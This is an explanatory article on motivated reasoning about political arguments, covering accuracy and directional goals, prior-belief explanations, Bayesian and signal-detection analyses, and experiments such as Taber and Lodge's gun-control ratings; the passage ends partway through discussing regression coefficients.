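# Motivated reasoning about political arguments: accuracy goals, directional goals and political identity

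## What motivated reasoning is

Motivated reasoning is reasoning guided by a goal. The goal may be to reach the correct answer (an accuracy goal) or to reach a particular answer (a directional goal). People who use the term without explanation usually mean the directional kind. Psychologists first studied it in how people judge their own talents, health and failures. Political scientists then used it to explain why citizens with opposite views can read the same material and each conclude that their own side argued better.

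In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) asked students at Stony Brook University to read eight short arguments about gun control, four for stricter control and four against, and score the strength of each from 0 to 100. They told the students to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly, and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Supporters of stricter control still gave higher scores to the arguments for it, and opponents to the arguments against it. This pattern was clearest among students who felt strongly or knew a lot about politics. Averaged over all the students, the eight arguments scored about equally well, so the gap did not arise because one side had better arguments.

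The prior attitude effect is people's tendency to rate congruent arguments, which support what they already favour, as stronger than incongruent ones, which oppose it. Ditto et al. (2019) pooled many experiments on this kind of judgement and used the broader term partisan bias for judging otherwise identical information more favourably when it suits one's political side.

The students may have two kinds of goal, which the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She counted any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is. A directional goal is the wish to reach one particular conclusion, and Taber and Lodge call it a partisan goal when they write about politics. Some goals are neither. Molden and Higgins point out in *Motivated Thinking* that a person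 may simply want a clear decision and not much mind which. A person can have accuracy and directional goals at the same time. The opponent of gun control may sincerely try to be fair, as the experimenters asked, and also want the case for control to fail. A directional goal does not imply dishonesty, because in Taber and Lodge's view people are largely unaware of how much their existing attitudes affect them.

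Political identity is a person's sense of belonging to a party or an ideological camp, as distinct from their opinion on an issue. The two usually align, but for a loyal Republican who favours stricter gun laws, an argument for those laws matches their opinion and conflicts with their party's position. Taber and Lodge sorted arguments by the students' attitudes to the issue, not by their party, so the prior attitude effect they found primarily concerns opinions.

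### Wishes or prior beliefs

The scores alone do not show whether a wish produced them. The opponent may want gun control to be a bad idea, and so look for flaws in the arguments for it. Or the opponent may have read for years that such laws fail, so that an argument that they work seems far-fetched, as it would to anyone who had read the same things, whatever they wanted to be true.

Psychologists had long debated this choice before Kunda wrote. Early researchers assumed that people can believe things because they want to. Critics challenged that assumption in the 1970s, and much of the debate was about the finding that people tend to take credit for their successes and blame their failures on luck or circumstances. The motivational explanation was that people do this because it flatters them. Dale Miller and Michael Ross replied in 1975 that most of the studies could be explained without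 such a motive. As *Relocating Motivational Effects* (Anderson and Slusher, 1986) summarises their point, people generally expect to succeed, and an outcome they expected looks more like their own doing.

The same objection applies to a 1965 study by Kassarjian and Cohen, which found that smokers were less persuaded than nonsmokers by the Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. As Kunda concedes, smokers may have thought smoking less dangerous before they saw the report. If so, they were only judging new evidence by what they already believed, rather than rejecting it because they did not want to believe it.

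The dispute was hard to settle because of how researchers created differences in motivation. They either compared people who already wanted different things, and who had usually come to believe different things too, or gave some participants a success and others a failure. A failing mark makes people want to discredit the test, but it also gives someone who has always done well a good reason to doubt it. With enough ingenuity, either camp could explain any result, and in 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that nobody could win the argument on those terms. Molden and Higgins call what followed an "uneasy armistice".

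Some evidence withstood the objection. Molden and Higgins describe an experiment by Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan in which people took an intelligence test, pedalled hard on an exercise bicycle while the experimenters scored it, and heard one, five or nine minutes after the ride that they had done well or badly. After one minute, people were still worked up and knew that the exercise was the reason. After five, they were still worked up but no longer connected this with the exercise, so they took it for a reaction to their result. After nine, they had calmed down. The five-minute group strongly credited ability for success and blamed bad luck for failure, while the other two groups showed only small differences. Prior expectations do not easily explain this pattern, because a few minutes' wait does not change what people believe about their own intelligence.

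Kruglanski (2001), in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, finds this sort of evidence persuasive, as well as signs that people become physically aroused and feel bad when they meet information that contradicts opinions they value. He also notes that Miller and Ross, who had doubted these motives, later produced some of the best evidence for them.

Anderson and Slusher combined the rival explanations. In their model, a motive influences which of a person's beliefs about themselves seem relevant to the question, and the person then reasons from those beliefs in the ordinary way. Kunda's proposal is similar: goals influence which beliefs and rules of inference people use. This approach narrows the dispute but doesn't end it, because researchers still have to show that the motive was present in a given case.

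Motivated reasoning is particularly hard to identify in politics because Democrats and Republicans differ in what they have heard and read as well as in what they would like to be true. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) were still trying to remove this obstacle in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say what prior beliefs can explain, one needs a standard for how beliefs ought to respond to evidence. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use when one states probabilities as odds. A claim with a probability of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4; a claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then:

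posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how probable a person thinks the claim is before they see the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds express how probable the person should think the claim is after seeing the evidence.

Suppose a supporter of gun control thinks it 80% likely that a city's new permit law reduced shootings, and an opponent thinks it 20% likely. A study then reports a fall in shootings. Such a report is three times as likely if the law worked as if it did not. The supporter's odds rise from 4 to 12, or about 92%, and the opponent's rise from 0.25 to 0.75, or about 43%. Both followed Bayes' rule exactly and moved towards the claim, but they still disagree about whether the law probably worked. Continued disagreement after seeing the same evidence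 is therefore not by itself a sign that anyone reasoned badly.

The problem arises when a person's prior belief or wish influences the likelihood ratio they assign to the evidence. Taber and Lodge state the usual requirement that people collect and weigh new information independently of the judgment they already hold. If the opponent treats the study as worthless, they are using a ratio of 1 and stay at 20%, and they could be doing this because they dislike the conclusion. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) builds a formal model along these lines, in which a preference distorts how a person perceives the link between evidence and truth, which then alters their final belief.

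But an opponent with no such dislike could also arrive at a ratio of 1. If they honestly think these researchers would have reported a fall in shootings whatever had happened, the report is equally probable either way, so 1 is the correct ratio given that belief. We can therefore use Bayes' rule to find where the disagreement lies, but not to determine what caused it.

### Telling true from false, and being willing to say "true"

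Many later experiments ask people whether statements are true or false, and researchers analyze the answers using signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells true statements from false ones, from the acceptance threshold, which is how convincing a statement must seem before the person judges it true. A simple count of mistakes doesn't distinguish between the two.

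Both are calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of true statements that a person calls true, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of false statements that the person calls true. In the first study in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, the hit rate averaged 46% and the false alarm rate 28%. Participants could tell true statements from false ones to some extent, but they were also rather hard to convince, since they rejected more than half of the true statements.

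To calculate the two measures, one converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, written z:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A threshold above zero means a leaning towards "false", and one below zero a leaning towards "true". Here is an invented reader who judges a mixture of congruent and incongruent statements:

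| Statements | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Incongruent | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 |

This reader tells true from false equally well in both rows, so the political slant is entirely in the threshold. Measuring sensitivity alone would reveal no partisan bias, although the reader accepts twice as many falsehoods from their own side as from the other. Gawronski et al. therefore define partisan bias as a lower acceptance threshold for congruent information.

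Real people's judgments look much like the invented reader's. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, people judged whether statements by politicians were true. Agreeing with a statement's politics raised their general tendency to call it true, with an effect size of about 0.66. They were also slightly better at telling true statements from false ones when they agreed with the politics, but that effect size was only about 0.08.

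Prior beliefs can produce a difference in thresholds, so such a difference is not a direct measure of wishful thinking. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an ideal judge calls a statement true once its posterior odds exceed 1. A statement with prior odds of 4 then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above one quarter, while a statement with prior odds of 0.25 needs a ratio above 4. Someone who believes that their own side's claims are more often true will therefore set a lower bar for them, even without wanting them to be true. The new measure is thus still open to the old dispute over whether prior beliefs or motives explain the difference.

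### Ratings, opinions and survey answers

The score a person gives an argument may not match its effect on their opinion, and the answer they give in a survey may not match either one.

In the permit law example, the supporter might give the study its proper likelihood ratio of 3 while the opponent marks it down to 1.5, which is the kind of gap meant by the prior attitude effect. The opponent's belief would still rise, from 20% to about 27%, so a person can underrate the other side's evidence and still be moved by it. Something like this happened in an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment one study suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. People found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted their view. But Kunda points out that earlier in the session, after reading a single study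 and before receiving a list of criticisms of it, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion. A reader may also think an argument excellent and not change their belief, because they have heard it before and already taken it into account.

Taber and Lodge therefore measured how students judged the arguments separately from whether their attitudes changed. The students scored each argument and answered six questions about their own position before and after the task. Lord and his colleagues had instead asked people whether their attitudes had become more extreme. Taber and Lodge object that people's impression that they have changed is poor evidence that they have. Several later studies that compared answers before and after had failed to find the same hardening of views.

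Even when asked directly about their position, people may not report their actual opinion. They may guess, or pick the answer that sounds loyal to their party. A single question can also miss a change in opinion because its scale has a maximum. If a supporter of gun control marks 9 on a nine-point question before reading, they cannot mark anything higher afterwards, even if their view has hardened.

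## How accuracy goals and directional goals change reasoning

Kunda thought the dispute over motives and prior beliefs had lasted partly because so few researchers had studied how wanting a conclusion leads people to believe it. She observed that people use only some of what they know at any one time. Someone judging an argument about gun control recalls a few facts and a few rules of thumb about what makes a study trustworthy, and might recall different ones on another day. Kunda proposed that goals affect this selection. In her account, people with an accuracy goal use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate to the question, while people with a directional goal use the ones they consider most likely to produce the answer they want.

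### Accuracy goals

Careful thinking takes effort, so people usually stop once they have an answer that seems good enough. They think for longer if a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Experimenters therefore create an accuracy goal by making the consequences of being wrong more serious without making any particular answer more attractive. They often do this by telling people that they will have to justify their judgement to someone else, which psychologists call accountability.

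Philip Tetlock ran a series of experiments on accountability in the 1980s. In one, people read the evidence in a simulated murder trial. Readers tend to give too much weight to the evidence they read first, but those who expected to justify their verdict did not, and they also remembered the evidence better. In another, which Molden and Higgins describe, people read an essay for or against affirmative action and learned that the experimenter had assigned the writer's position. Readers under no special pressure still assumed that the writer believed it, but those who expected to discuss their reasons judged the writer to be neutral, whichever essay they had read.

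Kunda points out that accountability did not make judgements any milder among those of Tetlock's readers who learned that the writer had been free to choose a side. The accountable readers were cautious only where caution was right, rather than avoiding extreme judgements altogether. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found that accountability also improved accuracy. They showed people a stranger's answers to 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict some of the stranger's other answers. Accountable participants wrote more complex descriptions of the stranger, predicted better and were less overconfident.

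In the trial and essay experiments, the demand for justification had no effect when Tetlock told people about it after they had read the material but before they gave their judgement. People who merely wanted to look reasonable could still have toned down their verdicts at that point, so Kunda concludes that accountability works by changing how carefully people take in the information.

Accountability can also come too late if people have already taken a side. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their thoughts on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected to explain their views to another participant, who might be liberal, conservative or of unknown opinions. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating their position and others afterwards.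 People who knew the listener's views shifted their own to be closer to the listener's. Those who didn't know, and hadn't yet stated a position, thought in the most complex way and tried to anticipate objections. But people who had already stated a position spent most of their effort defending it.

Holding people accountable can make them want to please a listener or look consistent, as well as to be accurate. In the gun control experiment, Taber and Lodge had students answer questions about their own position before rating the arguments. Expecting to explain the controversy to others may have encouraged the students to defend that position as well as to be fair.

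Even a pure accuracy goal does not guarantee accuracy. According to Kunda, people must also have a better method, recognise it as better and be able to call it to mind. If they are wrong about which method is better, trying harder can make their judgments worse. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) had 160 students predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read details that other students had rated as useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month. These details should have made no difference, but they made predictions less extreme, especially among students who were held accountable for their predictions. Accountable students also responded more strongly to additional relevant information, so general caution doesn't explain the effect. They used more of the information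 they were given but were no better at telling which of it was useful.

### Directional goals

In Kunda's account, a person with a directional goal also tries to reason well. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. They search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it, and may combine these into new beliefs, but do not notice that their search is one-sided. For example, a student who wants to do well at university remembers past successes more readily than failures, and perhaps works out a theory of why someone with their personality ought to succeed. The student then feels entitled to be confident, without realizing that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a term from Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

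Some evidence supports each part of this process. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested memory by leading some people to believe that introverts do better in life and others that extraverts do, then asking them to recall times they had been outgoing or reserved. People who had come to see introversion as desirable recalled more introverted memories, and recalled them sooner and faster.

In an experiment by Klein and Kunda, people formed new beliefs that helped them think less of an opponent. Participants expected to play a history quiz with or against a man who had just answered every sample question correctly. Those who expected to play against him judged him worse at history than those who expected him as a partner. They also thought that the average student would do better at the quiz and that luck played a larger part. Both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive. Nobody had asked them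 to find excuses, and they had no other reason to care how the average student would do.

Kunda cites a study by Ginossar and Trope on how goals affect people's choice of inference rules. Participants read that a witness had reported that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. They knew how reliable the witness was and how likely the car was to be green before the witness's report. People typically ignore this prior probability, but participants who answered as if they were the lawyer for the green car company used it, and they estimated a much lower chance that the car was green when the prior probability was low. They seem to have chosen the rule because it helped their case, but Kunda cautions that playing a lawyer may have made them think harder in general, and the rule they found may just have happened to suit them. Ruling this out would require showing that people with the same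 goal drop the rule when it would hurt them.

In the studies closest to the rating of political arguments, published in 1987, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, or among women when a similar article described only mild health problems. Kunda assumed that men and women hold much the same beliefs about caffeine, and so concluded that the women who consumed a lot doubted the article because of what it would mean for them if it were true.

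Sherman and Kunda (1989) wanted to know at what point in reading such doubts arise. Their participants read a detailed description of a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down the progress of a serious disease. Readers were less persuaded when the result was unwelcome to them, as the first was to heavy caffeine consumers and the second to light consumers, who were missing out on the protection. These readers listed fewer strengths of the research and rated its methods lower, including the sample size, the use of self-reports and the prestige of the research institution. Most people would accept these as fair grounds for judging a study, but the readers applied them more strictly when they disliked the result.

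Effort also matters. Molden and Higgins describe a later experiment by Liberman and Chaiken, again with reports linking caffeine to disease, in which the most threatened women worked hardest at finding flaws and found the most. In experiments by Ditto and colleagues, people were much less critical of unwelcome evidence when they had to do a distracting task at the same time. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, distinguish two possible effects of a directional goal. It may change the kind of reasoning people do, as Kunda emphasised, or how much of it they do before they accept or reject something. Both effects can occur at once, and researchers have not yet worked out how much each contributes.

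### The limits of wishful thinking

Kunda wrote that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". If they cannot find a decent justification for the conclusion they want, they accept the unwelcome one.

The experiments that show bias also show its limits. Participants who expected to play against the quiz expert still judged him better than average. Sherman and Kunda's threatened readers could tell the study's strong parts from its weak ones, but thought the strong parts less strong than other readers did. Extraverts who learned that introverts succeed rated themselves as slightly less extraverted, but still far more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. Kunda finds the same pattern in older experiments in which students endorsed a law limiting free speech, which gave them a motive to think they had meant it. They became less opposed to the law but continued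 to oppose it.

How far people can reason toward a conclusion they want depends on how much room the information leaves for interpretation. People who expect to go on a date with someone usually come to like that person more from a description or a recording. Omoto and Borgida did not find this among white men expecting to date a white woman, but those men had only a list of uninformative preferences, such as favourite foods and colours. Kunda suggests that the list gave them nothing to build a good impression from. Similarly, people flatter themselves more about vague qualities such as sensitivity than about precise ones such as punctuality. Arguments about gun control leave plenty of room for interpretation, because people can nearly always ask whether the right places were compared or whether something else changed in the same year.

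Kunda reasoned that if people need a justification for believing what they want, anything that makes them better at constructing justifications might increase their bias. An accuracy goal makes people think longer and search more widely. If they also have a directional goal, they could use the extra thinking to defend the conclusion they prefer, and people who would suffer serious consequences for being wrong might defend it hardest. Most researchers assumed the opposite, that a strong accuracy goal would weaken the effect of any other goal.

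Kunda saw a hint in dating experiments that closer attention might contribute to bias. In one by Berscheid and colleagues, people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, as one would expect if they wanted to know what the person was like. They also liked that person better than the other two. The closer attention had not removed the bias, but this doesn't show that the attention caused it. Kunda noted that nobody had seriously tried to test that idea, which would require varying accuracy and directional goals in the same experiment, as researchers later did.

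### A model of the trade-off

In 2019 the political scientist Andrew Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, put the two goals into one formula. Suppose a person wants to estimate some quantity θ, such as how well a politician is doing, and receives a piece of news s. Their conclusion is the value of θ that maximizes

log f(θ | s) + v(θ)

Here f(θ | s) is how probable each value of θ is after the news, according to Bayes' rule, and v(θ) is how much the person likes believing that value. The first term represents the accuracy goal and the second the directional goal. Without the second term, the person would choose the most probable value.

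If the probabilities follow a normal curve with mean m and variance σ², the first term equals a constant minus (θ − m)²/2σ². Small departures from m therefore cost little in plausibility, and larger ones cost increasingly more. The person moves away from m until a further step would lose as much plausibility as it gains in comfort, which happens when

conclusion − m = v′ × σ²

where v′ is the extra value of concluding one point higher. The distortion is the strength of the wish multiplied by the remaining uncertainty. This is Kunda's limit in mathematical form: people can deceive themselves most where they know least.

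Suppose a reader is rating a favoured politician's performance. Before any news, the reader's best guess is 50, with a variance of 100. A newspaper report then suggests a performance of 30, also with a variance of 100. An unbiased reader would give the guess and the report equal weight and arrive at 40, with a remaining variance of 50. If the reader has a constant pull of 0.2 in the politician's favour, multiplying it by the remaining variance gives a distortion of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the reader concludes 50.

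Now suppose the report is more reliable, with a variance of 25. It should get four times the weight of the earlier guess, so the unbiased estimate is (50 + 4 × 30)/5 = 34, and the remaining variance is 20. The same wish now adds only 4 points, so the conclusion is 38. The table also shows an opponent of the politician, with an equally strong pull downwards.

| | Unbiased reader | Supporter | Opponent |
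|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| After the noisy report | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| After the reliable report | 34 | 38 | 30 |

How far people move after reading the noisy report doesn't show who is more biased. The supporter would have said 70 before reading it and says 50 afterward, a move of 20 points, twice as far as the unbiased reader. The report had this effect even though 50 is also the unbiased guess from before the news. The opponent has not moved at all, because the report only confirmed what they had already concluded.

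The table also shows why motives are hard to distinguish from prior beliefs. A person with no wish in the matter might expect the politician to score 70, again with a variance of 100. Bayes' rule gives this person 70 before the report, 50 after the noisy one and 38 after the reliable one, exactly the supporter's figures. With a constant pull, wanting a good result has the same effect as having expected one, however many reports the person reads. Little describes a related problem in which two people start with the same beliefs and see the same news, but reach different conclusions because they want different things. A researcher who then measures those conclusions and treats them as prior beliefs will attribute the next disagreement to the priors, although different wishes produced those beliefs. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change what people want without changing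 their information, as Klein and Kunda did by making the same man a partner or an opponent.

Little was mainly interested in beliefs that people have no particular wish about. A supporter may not care about the newspaper itself, but if it has a grudge against the politician, the bad report is less damning. Suppose that 75 of the noisy report's 100 points of variance come from not knowing how slanted the newspaper is, and the other 25 from chance. An unbiased reader who started with no view about the slant would conclude that it had lowered the politician's reported score by 7.5 points, while the supporter would conclude 15. The supporter's wish is only about the politician, but it doubles their estimate of the newspaper's slant, much as the quiz players' wish about their opponent changed what they thought of the average student.

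The model conflicts with Kunda on one point. Little proves that giving more weight to accuracy always makes a person's conclusion more plausible. In the noisy example, doubling that weight halves the distortion, from 10 points to 5. Kunda conjectured that an accuracy goal might increase bias, because people who think harder would change their minds about what the evidence is worth. For example, a supporter who studied the reliable report closely, found a string of objections and ended up treating it like the noisy one would move from 38 back to 50. This cannot happen in the model, because it fixes the value of the evidence in advance.

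### How well the account holds up

Kunda acknowledged that prior beliefs, rather than directional goals, could explain some of the findings she cited, including most of those on how people judge scientific evidence. In two experiments, students rated a medical test as less accurate if it had found something wrong with them. But students generally expect to be healthier than average, so they had some reason to doubt such a result. Sports fans who blame a defeat on a fluke may already have known that their team was good. Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on capital punishment has the same weakness.

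The 1987 caffeine study was designed to avoid this problem and does so better than most, but its controls don't rule out personal experience as an explanation. A woman who drinks a lot of coffee and feels well has some evidence that coffee does women no serious harm, but weaker evidence against a mild effect, which she might not have noticed. A man who drinks as much has learned nothing about its effects on women. These differences in experience could produce the whole pattern, including the absence of an effect among men and for mild risks.

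The experiments that assigned people to a role at random are harder to explain without motivation. Whether someone expects to play with a man or against him is no evidence of how much history the man knows, and expecting to date someone is likewise no evidence of what that person is like. Kunda considers it a strength of all these studies that no purely cognitive explanation seems to fit them. She also found that people think their own qualities are the ones that lead to success, but conceded in 1990 that people with different qualities might just have different beliefs about success. Random assignment later helped address this objection. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) reported three studies in which people favoured such self-serving theories under conditions that put pressure on their self-esteem, but not when that pressure was absent.

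Her evidence that wishes affect conclusions is thus stronger than her evidence about how they do it. She called the case for a one-sided memory search "by no means ironclad". For example, people who list introverted memories may want to appear introverted, though that would not easily explain why they also recall them faster. Later work has added little support for this part of the theory. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found people remember congruent information better than incongruent information, but the effect was small and varied a lot between studies. They add that motivated people may have good reason to remember the other side's points, so they can answer them. Better memory for either side could then count as a sign of motivated reasoning, which makes memory a poor test of it. They regard biased evaluation of evidence, as in the caffeine studies, as the clearest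 case.

Kunda also raised the possibility that a wish only suggests a question, which would make the effects of motives hard to distinguish from those of beliefs. People who would like to be extraverted ask themselves "Am I extraverted?", and people generally answer such questions by looking for examples that fit. In one study, participants asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour, and rated themselves as more extraverted, than participants asked whether they were introverted. If a wish only suggests the question, an expectation could suggest the same one and lead to the same reasoning. Sherman and Kunda saw a sign of this when readers examined the implausible claim that caffeine is good for health about as critically as they examined threatening claims. Alternatively, a wish may keep people asking questions, so that after finding a study's method sound, they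 ask whether the researcher is incompetent, and then whether the results are weak. Kunda could not tell which explanation was right.

Hutmacher and colleagues find that researchers still disagree about when directional reasoning starts. In Kunda's account, any preference can trigger it, so a coffee drinker might resist bad news about coffee just because they enjoy it. Carpenter argues that preferences matter only to the extent that they are part of how a person sees themselves, so the coffee drinker would resist the news only if they thought of themselves as a coffee drinker. However, psychologists have found similar biases in simple learning tasks unrelated to the self, though they do not know whether the same mechanism is responsible.

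Hutmacher and colleagues think that researchers can name many possible triggers of motivated reasoning but often cannot say which one is at work in a given case. In politics, this uncertainty makes it hard to decide what to measure. A researcher can ask about people's opinion of a particular policy or about the ideology and identity behind it. Identity may explain why the same people show bias on guns, climate and the death penalty, but it would give the wrong prediction for a conservative who strongly supports climate policies.

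Researchers also disagree about whether accuracy and directional goals are separate. Some treat them as opposite ends of one scale, so that the more someone wants a particular answer, the less they care about being right. Hutmacher and colleagues prefer to keep them apart, because people often hold several goals at once, even contradictory ones. *Motivated explanation* takes a similar view of how people explain events, in which the wish to get an explanation right and the wish for a particular one may reinforce each other or conflict. Kunda's conjecture makes sense only if the goals are separate, because on a single scale, pushing people towards accuracy would by definition make them less partisan.

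## How people rate, read and choose political arguments

Kunda counted any preference about the outcome as a possible directional goal, but said little about where preferences come from. Taber and Lodge proposed that political preferences come from feelings. People who have thought about gun control have formed a liking or dislike for it, and their memory stores that feeling with the idea. When they next read the words "gun control", the feeling comes back automatically, before they have had time to think about the argument. Psychologists call this hot cognition. The feeling then sets the directional goal. An argument that agrees with the feeling seems sound, so the reader moves on, but one that clashes with it seems wrong, so the reader starts looking for a flaw.

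Lodge and Taber tested the first step in separate reaction-time experiments. They briefly showed people the name of a politician, a group or an issue, followed by an unrelated word that people had to classify as pleasant or unpleasant. People classified the word faster when it matched their feeling about the name, although the task gave them no reason to evaluate the name.

Kunda would also expect readers to find fault with arguments they dislike, but she attributed most of the bias to their subsequent search for a justification. Taber and Lodge accept that people search in this way and add that the feeling steers the search from the start. If the bias lay only in the search, people who knew about it and tried to be fair could deliberately recall the other side's facts as well. But if a feeling has already made one argument look sound and the other suspicious, they may not notice anything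 to correct.

Taber and Lodge derived several predictions from this theory. People should show the prior attitude effect even when asked to be even-handed. They should also show a disconfirmation bias, spending more effort on attacking incongruent arguments than on examining congruent ones. When they can choose what to read, they should show a confirmation bias, choosing arguments from their own side. These effects should lead to attitude polarization, in which people on both sides hold more extreme attitudes after seeing the same mixed evidence. Taber and Lodge expected all of these effects to be largest among people with strong attitudes, because their feelings are more intense, and among people with high political sophistication (those who score well on a quiz about politics), because they have more facts to argue with.

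### Earlier evidence that people check unwelcome claims harder

Peter Ditto and David Lopez used the phrase "motivated skepticism" in 1992 for people's tendency to demand more evidence before accepting a conclusion they dislike. In one of their experiments, people turned over cards with information about a fellow student. As Decision Science News describes it, people who liked the student kept looking for a reason to say something nice about him, while people who disliked him stopped after a few cards.

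In another experiment, people tested their saliva with a paper strip that they believed would show whether they lacked an enzyme. They also believed that people without the enzyme were more likely to get pancreatic disorders. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some people that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy and told others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those told it meant a deficiency took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it. Since the experimenters decided what the strip meant, the two groups did not differ beforehand in what they knew about enzymes or paper strips. Both groups may have expected to be healthy, though, which would have given the people who got bad news a reason to check a surprising result.

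Edwards and Smith (1996) brought political arguments into this research with *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. They started from Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on capital punishment, in which people read each study along with criticisms of it. Edwards and Smith thought this might have prompted people to criticise when they otherwise would not have, so they gave people only the arguments and left them to think of their own objections.

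The researchers first surveyed 112 students at the University of Michigan on 45 statements. They picked seven issues that divided the students about evenly and that supporters and opponents said they knew about equally well. These included the death penalty, hitting children as a punishment, hiring minorities, and parental consent for abortion. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students came to the laboratory and read two arguments on each issue, one for each side. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion. One argument was that the death penalty carries a chance of executing innocent people, so the state should abolish it. The students rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 7. In the instructions, the researchers stressed that students should judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

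On five of the seven issues, students rated the incongruent argument about half as strong as the congruent one and spent longer reading it. They then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On those five issues, students who disagreed with the conclusion wrote more objections to it than students who agreed. The two exceptions were the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. Students had said they knew little about either, and Edwards and Smith suggest they cared less about defending their views on them.

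Edwards and Smith wanted these measures to distinguish between three explanations of the prior attitude effect. The simplest is that people have more material in memory for their own side, so what they recall counts against the other side's arguments. Another, which they attribute to Kunda, is that people search their memory to support their preferred conclusion whichever argument they are reading. Their own explanation is that people mostly accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value, and search their memory at length only when an argument conflicts with those beliefs.

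| Explanation | Rating of incongruent arguments | Number of thoughts about them | Time spent on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know more in favour of their own side | Lower | Same as for congruent ones | No clear prediction |
| People always search for support for their own view (Kunda, as Edwards and Smith read her) | Lower | Same | Same |
| People search for objections when they disagree | Lower | More | Longer |
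| Result on most issues | Lower | More | Longer |

The results support the last explanation, although the difference in the total number of thoughts was statistically reliable on only three issues. Edwards and Smith interpret Kunda rather narrowly here, although elsewhere in the paper they list her among the researchers who had already suggested that people examine unwelcome arguments more closely. Their results are better evidence against the idea that memory search works the same way for every argument than against Kunda's general view that goals guide reasoning.

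People may also take longer to read the other side's arguments because those arguments are less familiar. Edwards and Smith did not measure familiarity, so they could not rule this out completely. But they point out that people who took longer to read an argument also listed more thoughts about it, which suggests that these readers used the extra time to think up replies.

In their second experiment, they looked at emotion. They gave 212 students at Brown University a quiz about the death penalty and invited back only those who scored close to the average, so that all 85 participants had similar knowledge of the subject. Participants read one argument against the death penalty. Supporters rated it weaker than opponents did and listed an average of 5.21 thoughts about it, compared with 3.45 among opponents. Among supporters with equally extreme opinions, those who felt more strongly about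 the issue gave the argument lower ratings and listed more objections.

Many of these extra objections were repetitions. In the first experiment, one student responding to a statement against adoption by gay and lesbian couples wrote that these couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then, as a separate point, that they can provide as much monitoring and financial support. In the second experiment, people with strong feelings who disagreed with the argument repeated themselves much more than anyone else, although the instructions asked for distinct thoughts. Perhaps they wanted more objections than they had. Edwards and Smith also consider that strong emotion may have distracted them from noticing the repetition.

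These results support a role for feelings, as Taber and Lodge's theory requires, but they don't show that a wish caused the scrutiny. Edwards and Smith said their model doesn't specify why people defend their beliefs, and they listed the wish to be accurate among the possible reasons. Someone who wants the right answer may well look harder at a claim that contradicts what they think they know.

### The Stony Brook experiments

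Taber and Lodge used more elaborate arguments, and added a task in which people chose what to read. They ran two studies, with 126 and 136 students. The issues were affirmative action and gun control. In the rating task, students judged arguments from real interest groups, and did so in the same way for both issues.

To measure the prior attitude effect, Taber and Lodge ran regressions predicting students' ratings of the arguments from the attitudes they had reported beforehand. The four coefficients, for two issues in two studies, were 0.415, 0.471, 0.381 and 0.331. All are positive, which means that the more students favoured a policy, the higher they tended to rate arguments for it relative to arguments against it. The samples were too small for any single coefficient to be very precise, so the similarity of all four in sign and size is more informative.

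A coefficient of this kind does not show who departed from a fair rating, or in which direction. The same coefficient could result if students overrated the arguments they liked, underrated the ones they disliked, or did both. Bias on one side alone could also produce it. Suppose a fair rating for every argument is 50. If supporters of gun control give 70 to their own side's arguments and 50 to the other side's, while opponents give 50 to everything, ratings still vary with attitudes even though the opponents rated every argument fairly.

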